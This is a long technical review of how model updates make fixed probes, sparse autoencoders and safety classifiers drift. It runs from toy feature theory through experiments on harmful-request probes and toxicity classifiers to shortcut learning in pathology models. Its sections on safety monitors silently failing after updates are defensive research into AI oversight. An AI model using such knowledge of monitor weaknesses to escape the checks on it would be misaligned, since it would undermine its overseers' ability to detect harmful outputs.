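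With p readers, the update is the sum of p such terms, one along each reader. A feature vector perpendicular to every reader is not moved by its own errors, because no reader responds to it. In a 20-dimensional representation, five independent readers leave 15 dimensions for such vectors, and twenty leave none. A language model has at least one reader for each token in its vocabulary, usually far more than the number of dimensions, so it probably has no such vectors. Only readers that take part in training count, so the company could attach a hundred more probes to a finished checkpoint without making the model drift any faster.

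A language model also keeps the same output readers from one stage of training to the next. Masip and colleagues analyze this case for a classifier that sees no examples of its old classes during the new task. An extra term then pushes the active features away from the old classes' readers, because the correct score for an old class is always zero. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the strength of this push depends on the probability the model gives the old class, and it is small when that probability is low. If the analysis carries over to language models, then once a word disappears from the company's messages, training would push features away from its reader mainly in contexts where the model still gives the word a substantial probability.

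### Toy experiments on sharing, readers and depth

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions on a version of the model with 80 features and 20 dimensions, so the average capacity could not exceed 0.25. They trained it on five tasks in sequence, with five readers for each task. Each feature was active in 10% of the inputs, so about eight features were active at a time.

Tasks with shared features caused much more forgetting than tasks with separate features, which caused little. However, the shared features in this main comparison were uninformative about the new task, so the comparison did not test the conflict that the theory treats as the worst case.

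A second set of runs varied how many features the tasks shared and how the tasks used them. With all features shared, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 36% when the shared features were uninformative, 33% when the tasks' uses of them conflicted, and 21% when their uses agreed. The first two drops are clearly larger than the third, but they are close to each other and each is an average of only five runs, so it remains uncertain which of those two cases is worse.

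The 21% drop occurred because the new task strengthened the shared features, so the old readers, which had been fitted to shorter vectors, returned values that were too large. The information was not lost, since newly fitted probes performed almost as well as before. When half of the features were shared and uninformative, the drop was 26% for the original readers and 12% for new probes, so refitting reversed about half of the drop.

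Conflicting uses did more lasting harm. New probes still lost 16%, although the features had become longer and their capacities had risen. If capacity measured what refitting could recover, performance should have improved. Masip and colleagues suggest that the conflict rearranged the features so that their interference no longer cancelled out. Someone deciding whether to refit a tool would learn more from testing a refitted one than from computing capacities.

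Adding readers increased forgetting when the tasks shared features, as the theory predicts, and so did adding depth. Masip and colleagues isolated the effect of depth by inserting extra linear layers, which don't let the model compute any new functions. When tasks shared uninformative features, the deeper models lost nearly all of the capacity of earlier features. Some forgetting occurred even when tasks used separate features, mainly because the feature vectors changed length. With several layers, a feature vector is the product of many weights that other features also use, so an inactive feature is no longer protected as it was in the one-layer model. The company's language model is deep, so the company should expect drift even in features that the new month's messages don't contain.

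### The staleness penalty for a fixed dictionary

An SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole representation, so its failure shows up as reconstruction error. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) derive how much of that error comes from keeping an old dictionary. They study models trained repeatedly on their own output, but the derivation applies to any update. They use a linear autoencoder instead of an SAE, with no ReLU or sparsity penalty.

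The autoencoder keeps k perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix W, and discards the rest of the vector. Its reconstruction is ĥ = WWᵀh = Ph, where P projects h onto the chosen directions. If representations have mean zero and covariance matrix V, the expected error is

L(P, V) = E‖h − Ph‖² = tr[(I − P)V]

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. This is the variance in the discarded directions, so the best choice is to keep the k directions with the most variance. Let P₀ be the best projection for the old checkpoint and Pₜ the best for the current one, whose covariance is Vₜ. The staleness penalty is the extra error from keeping the old projection:

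S = L(P₀, Vₜ) − L(Pₜ, Vₜ) = tr[(Pₜ − P₀)Vₜ]

The penalty is never negative, because Pₜ is the best projection for the current data.

Suppose a two-dimensional representation has variance 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary has a single entry pointing along the first axis. The error is 1. An update then rotates both axes by an angle θ, and the error with the fixed entry becomes 9 sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 + 8 sin²θ. For a rotation of 20°, the error is about 1.94, of which 0.94 is the staleness penalty. Refitting the entry to the new main axis brings the error back to 1.

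At 10° the penalty would be only 0.24. The penalty grows with the square of the angle when the angle is small, so if the representation drifts steadily in one direction, the company could see little damage in the first few months and much more later.

With more dimensions, Gupte and colleagues bound the penalty using the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the old and new sets of directions. The penalty is at least this sum times the difference between the smallest variance the best dictionary keeps and the largest it discards, and at most this sum times the difference between the largest and smallest variances overall.

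The same change in covariance does more damage to a dictionary when the directions it keeps have only slightly more variance than those it discards. Suppose an update introduces a covariance of 0.5 between the two numbers in the example. If their variances are 9 and 1, the main axis turns by less than 4° and the penalty is 0.03. If their variances are 5.1 and 4.9, the axis turns by 39° and the penalty is 0.41.

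Error can also rise when the tool is not stale. If the variances grow from 9 and 1 to 12 and 4 along the same axes, the error rises from 1 to 4, but no other single direction would give a lower error. More SAE entries may also fire. A normally distributed entry passes a threshold of 2 in either direction about 5% of the time when its variance is 1 and about 32% of the time when its variance is 4. An engineer who saw both changes might blame the old dictionary, but refitting it would not reduce the error.

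The company can compute the penalty from the old dictionary and representations of current messages, without the deleted records. Like the probe's error rate, the penalty could also rise because the mix of messages has changed. If the company still has checkpoint 0, running the same current messages through it would help separate that cause from drift.

### Why reconstruction can return without useful entries

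Refitting a dictionary removes the staleness penalty, but its individual entries may still be less meaningful than before. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is a rotation of the entries, leaves the reconstruction unchanged because WQ(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, but it changes the entries from z to Qᵀz.

Suppose a dictionary has two entries, z₁ and z₂, and only z₁ responds to threats. After a 45° rotation, the new entries are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and have equal variance, each new entry accounts for only half of the variation in the threat signal. A probe that reads both entries can still recover z₁ exactly, but an engineer looking for a single threat entry will find two that each respond partly to threats and partly to something else. Gupte and colleagues observed this pattern in a small language model, though not consistently in a larger one.

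The argument is weaker for a real SAE than for a linear autoencoder. A threat of strength 1 once needed one active entry and now needs two, of sizes 0.71 and −0.71. ReLU can't output the negative one, and an SAE's training objective penalises the larger total magnitude. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a stronger version for exact reconstruction. If inputs combine the features in enough different ways, any other efficient dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many entries to describe an input. Training for sparsity should therefore push a refitted SAE back towards separate features. Experiments are needed to check whether it gets there in practice, since reconstruction error alone can't show this.

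A refitted dictionary may also miss rare features. If threats appear in one message in a thousand and have a feature vector of length 1, they contribute about 0.001 to the total variance, compared with the 10 in the earlier example. The dictionary could therefore omit threats with almost no effect on its average error.

### What the linear assumptions leave out

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that researchers disagree on how to state the linear representation hypothesis, and suggests that features encoding a quantity, rather than the presence of something, may be an exception. Masip and colleagues acknowledge that some features, such as days of the week, occupy several dimensions. They also assume that features stay linear throughout continual training, but question whether a faded feature does. If an update bent a straight feature into a curve, no linear refit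 could fully repair the tool.

The worked examples rotate every feature by the same angle, but real updates are more complicated. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measured how probes drifted while a model continued to train. Undoing a rotation recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing the space in roughly 16 to 64 independent directions. A more general linear correction with an offset restored the probes in all nine cases tested, so the drift in those cases could still be treated as linear.

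An offset matters because an update can shift all representations by the same amount. If every vector moves one unit to the left, the threat at (2, 0) moves to (1, 0) and the company's probe stops flagging it. This shift cannot be described simply as a rotation or scaling of the feature vectors, and the staleness derivation removes it by assuming that representations have mean zero.

The feature-reader model also starts with a complete list of the features that any task will ever need, which the company doesn't have. When a new kind of fraud appears in its messages, the company's model may form a new feature or split an old one, and the January dictionary has no entry for the result. The theory describes what happens to features that someone has already identified, but it can't be used to identify the features the model learned from the deleted months.

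## Experiments that run old tools on updated models

The simplest way to test whether an update breaks a tool is to run the old tool on the new checkpoint and count its errors. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026, and two of the results seem to contradict each other. In one, a toxicity classifier's accuracy fell to chance after a reported 1° change in the representations. In the other, probes for harmful requests kept working after further training had rotated the direction they depend on by up to 35°. Comparing these results requires the same measure of drift for both experiments.

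### How far a representation has moved

Suppose an update changes a message's representation from k to k′. The relative drift is the distance between the two divided by the original length, ‖k′ − k‖/‖k‖. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, splits the square of this number into a change of length and a change of direction:

‖k′ − k‖² / ‖k‖² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c)

Here ρ is the new length divided by the old one, and c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The first term is zero if the length stays the same, and the second is zero if the direction stays the same.

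An update that rotates a representation by 30° without changing its length gives ρ = 1 and c = 0.87. The squared drift is 0.27, so the representation has moved by 52% of its length. An update that halves the length and keeps the direction gives a similar drift of 50%. But in the earlier examples, the rotation made the company's search index rank the wrong case first, while the halving left its rankings unchanged.

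Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, compares how each checkpoint arranges the same inputs relative to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly scaling all the representations leaves CKA at 1, so a perfect score doesn't mean a fixed tool still works.

Wu applied both measures to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer language model, while teaching it to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. The experiment compared three ways of storing what the model learned. Two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. "Shared LoRA" trained the same adapter on all seven languages in turn, and "merged LoRA" trained a new adapter for each language and then added it to the model's weights. The third method changed only a lookup table inside the model that holds vectors for short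 runs of tokens, or n-grams. After the seventh language, Wu tested each version on maths and code problems, which were not part of the training.

| Method | Maths drift | Maths CKA | Change in maths loss | Code drift | Code CKA | Change in code loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram table only | 26% | 0.63 | −0.01 | 15% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Shared LoRA | 97% | 0.37 | −0.10 | 39% | 0.90 | +0.08 |
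| Merged LoRA | 64% | 0.13 | −0.09 | 35% | 0.91 | +0.02 |

Loss here is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a correct solution, so a negative change is an improvement. On maths, shared LoRA moved the representations furthest and improved the loss most. Merged LoRA moved them less but had a much lower CKA. On code, shared LoRA moved the representations far less than on maths, and the loss got worse.

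All three methods left the model's output layer unchanged. That layer is a fixed linear map, like the company's probe, and it turns the final representation into a score for every possible next token. It predicted maths solutions better after a 97% drift than before. The company can't count on its probe to do as well, because the probe takes no part in training. Training sends errors back through the output layer, which pushes the representations towards a form that layer can use, but nothing keeps them in a form the probe can use.

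Which update method looks safest also depends on the test inputs. Updating only the table looks safest on maths and code. But Wu also measured drift on held-out examples from each language, starting from the checkpoint that had just learned it. By the end of the sequence, the table method's drift on these examples averaged 39%, about the same as shared LoRA's 38% and more than merged LoRA's 30%. How much the model forgot of a language correlated with drift on that language's own examples (a rank correlation of 0.85), but not with drift on maths and code. The company would need last year's messages to run the equivalent test, and it has deleted them. If it measured drift on public text instead, it might get a misleadingly low figure.

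Monthly drifts don't simply add up, either. If each of twelve updates moves a representation by 10% of its original length, the total drift is 120% if they all push the same way, 35% if they are at right angles to one another, and could be close to zero if they undo one another. In Wu's experiment the updates partly undid one another. Right-angled steps would have made the final squared drift equal to the sum of the seven squared steps, but on maths it was 56% of that sum for shared LoRA, about 40% for merged LoRA and 15% for the table. The company would therefore need to compare checkpoint 12 directly with checkpoint 0 on the same inputs.

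It would also need to do this at the layer its tool reads. With shared LoRA, maths drift was 13% at the first layer, 139% at layer 36 and 100% at the last. Wu ran each training sequence only once, so repeating the runs could change the smaller differences between methods.

### A classifier that failed under simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a toxicity classifier much like the company's harmful-content probe in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They took 10,000 reader comments from news sites, half of them toxic, computed a representation of each with a small Qwen model, and rescaled every representation to length 1. They fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe whose score converts into a probability. On comments held out from training, the classifier had an AUC of about 0.85. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random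 negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

Next, Sahoo and colleagues added random noise to the representations without updating any model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every coordinate reduced AUC to about 0.5. With slightly more noise, the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. They describe the noise as a rotation of about 1° and conclude that routine updates can silently break safety classifiers.

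The noise was much larger than that. Each of the 896 coordinates received its own noise, and together these made a vector of length 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. A random vector in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original one, so a representation of length 1 turned by about 31°, whereas a noise vector of length 0.02 would have turned it by about 1°.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried two other kinds of drift, one that added the same vector to every representation and one that rotated them all. By their formulas, a magnitude of 0.02 means about 1° for the shift and 1.8° for the rotation, so the same magnitude stands for different amounts of change. They still report that all three kinds brought AUC close to chance at the largest magnitudes.

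The change in AUC is hard to explain for the common shift. If every representation moves by the same vector v, every score w·z + b changes by w·v, so the ranking of the comments stays the same. Rescaling to length 1 afterwards disturbs the ranking only slightly, because the lengths of the shifted vectors typically differ by less than 1%. The AUC should therefore barely move, and someone would have to rerun the published code to find out why it moved more.

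Even random noise has a larger effect than their analysis predicts. They estimate that at 0.02 the classifier's signal is still 2.79 times as strong as the noise. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, noise of that strength would lower an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.80. One possible reason is that the classifier divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before weighting it. If the comments' representations all point in similar directions, those standard deviations are small, and dividing by them magnifies the noise.

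The warning about confidence holds whatever the angle. A logistic regression's confidence depends on how far a score is from zero. A score of 2 means 88% confidence that a comment is toxic, and a score of −2 means the same confidence that it is harmless. Noise that turns one into the other makes the decision wrong but leaves the confidence unchanged. The company therefore couldn't rely on average confidence to detect such errors and would have to label some current messages after each update, as Sahoo and colleagues also recommend.

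They also claim that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic and harmless text about 20% harder to separate. But they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model to a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, so either the tuning or the difference in size could explain the result.

In an appendix, they acknowledge that real updates may produce a different kind of drift, and they list the size of drift in production as an unknown.

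### Probes on models that developers really trained further

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran old probes on real successor models. The experiment covered four base models, each with two published descendants: its developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled reasoning model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made the distilled models by training the base models on 800,000 samples curated with its much larger model R1.

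Tsatsos fitted a probe for harmful requests to each base model and ran it unchanged on both successors. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests written to share alarming words. For example, a safe prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart how to kill a person. The safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and Tsatsos measured how far the model had changed by computing the angle by which this direction turned.

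| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUC change | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

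The probes lost almost no performance, and the angle did not predict how well they transferred. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that Tsatsos never used for training, AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Small losses remain possible because there were only 450 XSTest prompts. The error margin for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that this margin is too narrow because the test folds share training data.

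Tsatsos also tried models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their representations had rotated by about 1° or less, the size of change Sahoo and colleagues thought they were testing. The AUC changed by at most 0.002.

### Why direction matters more than distance

In the same preliminary run, the average cosine between a prompt's representations in the base and distilled models ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, or angles of 16° to 38°. The noise that ruined the toxicity classifier turned representations by about 31°, a similar amount of drift, yet the two experiments had opposite results.

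The earlier probe example, in which a threat at (2, 0) scores 1, shows how this can happen. An update that moves the threat to (2, 1.5) leaves its score at 1, but one that moves it the same distance to (0.5, 0) lowers its score to −0.5, and the probe misses it. Only movement along the weight vector w changes a linear probe's score, and a representation with thousands of coordinates can move in many other directions.

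Independent noise shifts each message differently, including along w, so threats and ordinary messages mix. Even a refitted probe could not fully separate them again, because the noise has destroyed some of the information. Training changes weights that all messages pass through, so similar messages tend to move together and the gap between threats and ordinary messages can survive.

Even a rotation that does affect the probe may lower its performance only slightly. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two equally wide, round clouds. If the safety direction turns by an angle θ, a fixed probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to 0.90. The drop was larger in the earlier example, where a 30° rotation cut the reading of a threat from 1 to 0.37, because that example had only two dimensions and the message also contained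 a refund request. In two dimensions, a threat reader that loses alignment with threats must start responding to refund requests.

On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept between 88% and 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted, probably because part of the rotation was in directions the probes don't use. This pattern did not hold consistently for the instruction-tuned models, and Tsatsos treats it as exploratory.

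New probes fitted to the instruction-tuned models also scored slightly higher than the base models' probes, by 0.016 to 0.052. Because the two models in each pair had the same size and architecture, this is better evidence about instruction tuning than Sahoo and colleagues' comparison, which suggested the opposite.

### What a stable AUC can hide

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, but the company uses its probe to decide which ones to flag. On the base models, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of them. An update that raises all scores by the same amount would increase false flags without changing the AUC, and the company's staff would have more harmless messages to check.

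Part of what survived may have been sensitivity to wording. Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text of the prompts alone, using runs of three to five characters. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.728, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, while the probes on the base models ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, so the probe's advantage nearly vanished for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe that mainly detects alarming words should survive most updates, because the successor still has to represent those words. Its survival would be less reassuring if the company wanted it to recognise fraud in polite language.

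Changing the prompts also hurt the probes more than changing the model did. On the base models, the probes' AUC was roughly 0.1 to 0.2 lower on OR-Bench than on XSTest, whereas moving to a successor never lowered AUC by more than 0.015. If this holds for the company, a change in what its customers write could hurt the probe more than the monthly training does.

### Probes carried through pretraining

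Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested probes over a much longer stretch of training. Their probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, which lets developers track its progress in about three minutes instead of running an hour of tests. They fitted each probe to one checkpoint from a model's original training and applied it to later checkpoints.

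The best design from Liu and colleagues was a small network that reads the model's internal vectors at every layer. Fitted to OLMo-3-7B after 200,000 training steps, it had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. Another design makes small trained adjustments to the model's own weights. Its AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.568, which they attribute to changes in those weights. Whether a tool keeps working may therefore depend as much on which part of the model it attaches to as on how much the model changes.

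The results for Apertus-8B show why it helps to compare an old probe with a newly fitted one. A probe fitted after 400,000 steps scored 0.781 at that checkpoint and 0.716 at 800,000 steps. A new probe fitted at 800,000 steps scored only 0.727, so most of the drop occurred because that checkpoint's successes were harder to predict, not because the old probe had aged. By the final checkpoint, after about 2.6 million steps, the old probe scored 0.743 and a new one 0.786, so ageing had lowered the old probe's score by about 0.04.

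These results don't carry over easily to the company's probe. A simple linear probe had an AUC of only 0.58 on the checkpoint it was fitted to, so Liu and colleagues needed more complicated designs. Their probes also predict something that changes as the model learns, whereas whether something is a threat does not. A question's wording often shows how hard it is, so a probe might keep its score by recognising hard questions.

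Liu and colleagues also deliberately damaged OLMo-3-7B by adding random noise to its weights. The larger amount of noise lowered the model's average test score from 0.50 to 0.29. The probes still ranked questions well, with AUCs between 0.751 and 0.762. But the probe fitted to the undamaged checkpoint missed most of the decline, as its predicted average score fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. As with Tsatsos's threshold, the ranking held up better than the numerical values.

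### Where in the prompt a probe reads

Further training may affect representations at some positions in a prompt more than at others. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, the assistants that developers make from them through instruction tuning and related steps. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The prompt gave the text before the question.

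To locate what post-training had changed, Laubrock copied internal states from one checkpoint into another at chosen positions and observed the effect on the answer. This experiment used two models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage. From the middle layers upwards, copying states from the positions after the text transferred the change, but copying states from the text did not. In earlier layers, states from the text contributed in one of the two models.

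In the middle and upper layers, a probe that reads the customer's message should transfer better than one that reads the position where the model forms its answer. Tsatsos's probes averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, without the markers that normally surround a chat message, so their good results may not extend to a monitor that reads the start of the model's reply.

Because of the same stability, the company's harmful-content probe could give steady readings while the model's answers to the same messages got much worse. When Laubrock added 2,000 labelled authorship judgements to a model's fine-tuning data, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted on chat messages, while probes at the text positions hardly changed.

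### Frozen and refitted sparse autoencoders

Drift in most directions doesn't have to affect a probe, but it does affect the company's SAE, which has to reconstruct the whole representation. Tsatsos summarises earlier tests of SAEs on a single update, which had mixed results. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat version. On the first Gemma 2B model, the SAE trained on the base version reconstructed the chat version poorly. Galichin and colleagues found that reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse across pairs from three other model families, and that features fired in different patterns after the update.

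Gupte and colleagues, who derived the staleness penalty, tested SAEs over five successive updates to Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In one lineage, each generation trained only on text that the previous generation had produced. In a control lineage, each generation trained on a fresh slice of real text, with the same settings and number of tokens, about 5.1 million per generation.

The control is important because any further training can disturb a model. In the control, Pythia's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token, so lower is better) rose from 23.2 to about 30 in the first few generations and then levelled off, even though the text came from Pythia's original training corpus. Gemma's perplexity improved. After five generations, perplexity in the self-trained lineage was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

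The original Pythia SAEs became steadily worse in the self-trained lineage than in the control. They reconstructed representations less accurately and their activations became less sparse. This happened with three SAE designs and three dictionary sizes, and the largest dictionary, with 65,536 entries, degraded most. In Gemma, SAEs at deeper layers degraded more. An SAE at layer 5 stayed nearly stable, one at layer 12 declined moderately and one at layer 19 declined a lot.

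The company trains on real messages, so the SAEs' performance in the control lineage matters most to it. Gupte and colleagues report the SAE measurements only as gaps between the two lineages, and a gap could be small even if the old SAE had deteriorated badly in both. Pythia's perplexity rose by almost 30% in the control, so the SAE may well have lost some accuracy there too, but we can't tell how much from the gaps.

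Gupte and colleagues then refitted the original SAEs by training them further on each new checkpoint's representations. This requires only current inputs, so a company that had deleted its old data could do it. Refitting removed most of the reconstruction gap in both models. In Gemma, even the badly affected SAE at layer 19 reconstructed almost as well as in the control, though its activations remained slightly less sparse.

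Individual entries could be less useful than before even when reconstruction was accurate. Gupte and colleagues tested this with 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the language of a text. They fitted one set of probes to all the SAE's entries and others to only the best one, two or five. For Pythia, probes that used every entry did about as well as in the control. Probes restricted to a few entries did worse, especially those that used only one, and refitting the SAE did not fix this.

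The same pattern appeared in the earlier rotated-dictionary example. It matters because engineers name features from single entries. The company could detect it by checking how well its best single entry still predicts the labels on current messages.

Gemma did not consistently lose this concentration after refitting. Its larger size may have helped, but Gupte and colleagues also note that they stored its weights with 16-bit precision, which can round very small changes to zero, so the model may have changed less than the settings suggest. Switching off chosen entries gave mixed results in both models. Each lineage comes from a single training run, so it is too early to say whether the difference between Pythia and Gemma comes from scale, numerical precision or chance.

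### A frozen autoencoder during reinforcement learning

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an old SAE on a model that was changing as it learned to solve maths and code problems by reinforcement learning. Standard methods reward or penalise every token of a solution equally, depending on whether the final answer is correct. *SAEPO* instead compared each token's SAE features with those in other attempts at the same problem, and gave more credit to tokens that resembled parts of correct attempts.

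They trained the SAE before reinforcement learning began and applied it, frozen, to the changing model's representations throughout training. Their method improved average results by up to 6.63% on maths and 5.57% on code over the same training without it. The old SAE was therefore still useful for at least part of the training. On the smallest model the gains appeared early, when the model had changed least since the SAE was trained, so final accuracy is weak evidence of how well the SAE fitted the last checkpoint.

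The method also compares tokens that the same version of the model has just processed, so an SAE entry can change its meaning between versions without causing problems, as long as similar tokens still have similar features. The company's engineers need more from the SAE, since each entry must keep the meaning they gave it in January.

Reinforcement learning may be a mild test for old tools, since it changed the models little in Tsatsos's preliminary run. But that run covered only a handful of finished checkpoints, so it doesn't show what would happen to a tool attached to a model like Cursor's Composer, which goes through a new round of reinforcement learning every few hours.

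### How closely the tests resemble a year of updates

| Experiment | What changed the representations | Successive steps tested | Fixed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | Simulated noise, shift or rotation | No real update | Toxicity classifier |
| Tsatsos | Distillation or instruction tuning | One | Harmful-request probe |
| Liu and colleagues | Original training of one model | Up to seven later checkpoints | Probe for correct answers |
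| Gupte and colleagues | Training on generated text, or on fresh real text | Five | SAE |
| Wu | Seven languages in sequence | Seven | The model's own output layer |

We can't tell from a single update whether small losses accumulate. If monthly updates each lowered the probe's AUC by 0.015, Tsatsos's worst result (on OR-Bench), the AUC would fall by about 0.18 in a year. If the changes partly cancelled, as they did in Wu's experiment, it might hardly fall.

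Gupte and colleagues' control lineage most closely resembles the company's practice because it updates all the weights on new real text at every step. But its slices come from one shuffled corpus, so they lack the changes in subject and vocabulary that a year of customer messages would bring. In Wu's sequence, the material clearly changes at each step, but the training updates only adapters or a table, on a narrow task. Liu and colleagues cover far more training than either, within a single run.

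A better test would use a sequence like the 114 monthly web snapshots that Li and colleagues trained on. Researchers could fit a probe and an SAE to the first checkpoint, run both unchanged on every later checkpoint, and refit a second copy of each every month for comparison. They would also need to keep the same labelled test messages throughout, which the company's deletion rule does not allow.

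## Experiments on what downstream tools inherit

Even a tool refitted to every new checkpoint can inherit a fault from the model. If the model gives a fraudulent message and a routine invoice the same vector, every tool that uses that vector must treat them alike, no matter how good its training labels are.

More often, the representation keeps both the relevant distinction and an irrelevant one that is easier to extract. If the irrelevant one happens to match the labels, the tool will rely on it. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

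### How a classifier picks up a shortcut

Suppose a model for microscope images represents each tissue slide with two numbers. The first depends on the hospital's stain and scanner, and is 3 for hospital A and −3 for hospital B. The second is 1 for malignant tissue and −1 for benign. A pathologist labels four slides, two malignant from A at (3, 1) and two benign from B at (−3, −1).

A linear classifier starts with both weights at zero and trains until it scores malignant slides at 1 and benign slides at −1. Each training step adds a multiple of a slide's representation to the weights, so the weight on the hospital mark grows three times as fast as the weight on the disease. Training ends at w = (0.3, 0.1), which gives all four slides their target scores. But a malignant slide from hospital B, at (−3, 1), scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the classifier classifies it as benign.

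If the pathologist added that slide to the training set, the only exact solution would be w = (0, 1), which ignores the hospital. But real representations often have more dimensions than there are labelled slides, so a classifier can fit the added slide through a feature peculiar to that slide and keep using the hospital mark for the rest.

Foundation models are likely to record such marks. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out that self-supervised training on unlabelled images is designed to capture any differences in the data, including technical ones.

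### Hospital marks in pathology models

Public collections of tissue slides record which hospital each slide came from, so researchers can test whether a model's representations reveal the hospital without needing its training images. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 image patches from five hospitals and five types of cancer. A linear classifier using the vectors from one model, Phikon-v2, identified the hospital 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

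They also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. For the two cancer types with slides from all five hospitals, 20% of the neighbours that contributed to a wrong answer would come from the patch's own hospital by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours came from that hospital.

Kömen and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in all 20 models they tested. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

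Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured how much classifiers rely on the mark. They trained classifiers on six frozen models, using four cancer datasets with two hospitals each. They kept the number of training slides fixed but varied the selection so that the association between hospital and diagnosis rose in five steps from none to complete. At the middle step, if the groups were equal in size, three quarters of one class would come from hospital A and three quarters of the other from hospital B. The test slides had no such association, and accuracy on them fell across models and datasets as the association in the training slides rose.

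Accuracy depended heavily on the foundation model. On one breast cancer dataset, accuracy averaged over the whole range was 89% for classifiers built on CONCH and 62% for those built on KAIKO, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that gap may reflect how well each model represents the disease rather than shortcuts. But KAIKO's representations also showed the strongest hospital marks of the six models, and CONCH's were among the weakest. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar link across 20 models between a measure computed from their representations and the shortcuts that classifiers learn.

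Carretero and colleagues also tried to remove the mark with ComBat, a standard method that adjusts each hospital's representations to a common average and spread. ComBat lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 cases. The four-slide example suggests one reason. Subtracting each hospital's average there would turn every slide into (0, 0), removing the disease signal along with the mark. ComBat is designed to preserve biological differences, but it can't separate them from hospital differences when hospital and disease coincide completely.

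All these researchers knew which mark to look for, which the invented company does not.

### Early experiments on bias transfer

Two studies from 2022 reached partly opposite conclusions about whether a model's biases survive when someone adapts it to a new task.

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then adapted it using photographs without any people. The adapted classifier was still highly sensitive to people. In another experiment, the first dataset contained mostly older men and younger women. After they retrained the model's last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women, the model still tended to associate men with old age.

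They also found such effects in an unaltered standard model. Pasting a yellow circle onto a picture pushes a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, towards the answer "tennis ball". After the model was adapted to CIFAR-10, a dataset with no tennis-ball class, a yellow circle still skewed its answers. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were not sensitive to the circle in this way. Deliberately planted faults can also persist through later training. One such fault remained after the last layer was retrained, but retraining every layer on balanced data removed it.

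Salman and colleagues explain why bias persists using a linear classifier that starts from the old model's weights. Training changes those weights only along combinations of the new examples. With 200 new examples and 1,000 weights, the weights stay unchanged along at least 800 independent directions, so any bias in those directions remains. The company's probe would start from zero and have no old weights to keep, but an irrelevant cue can still shift the output of the frozen layers beneath it along a direction the probe uses.

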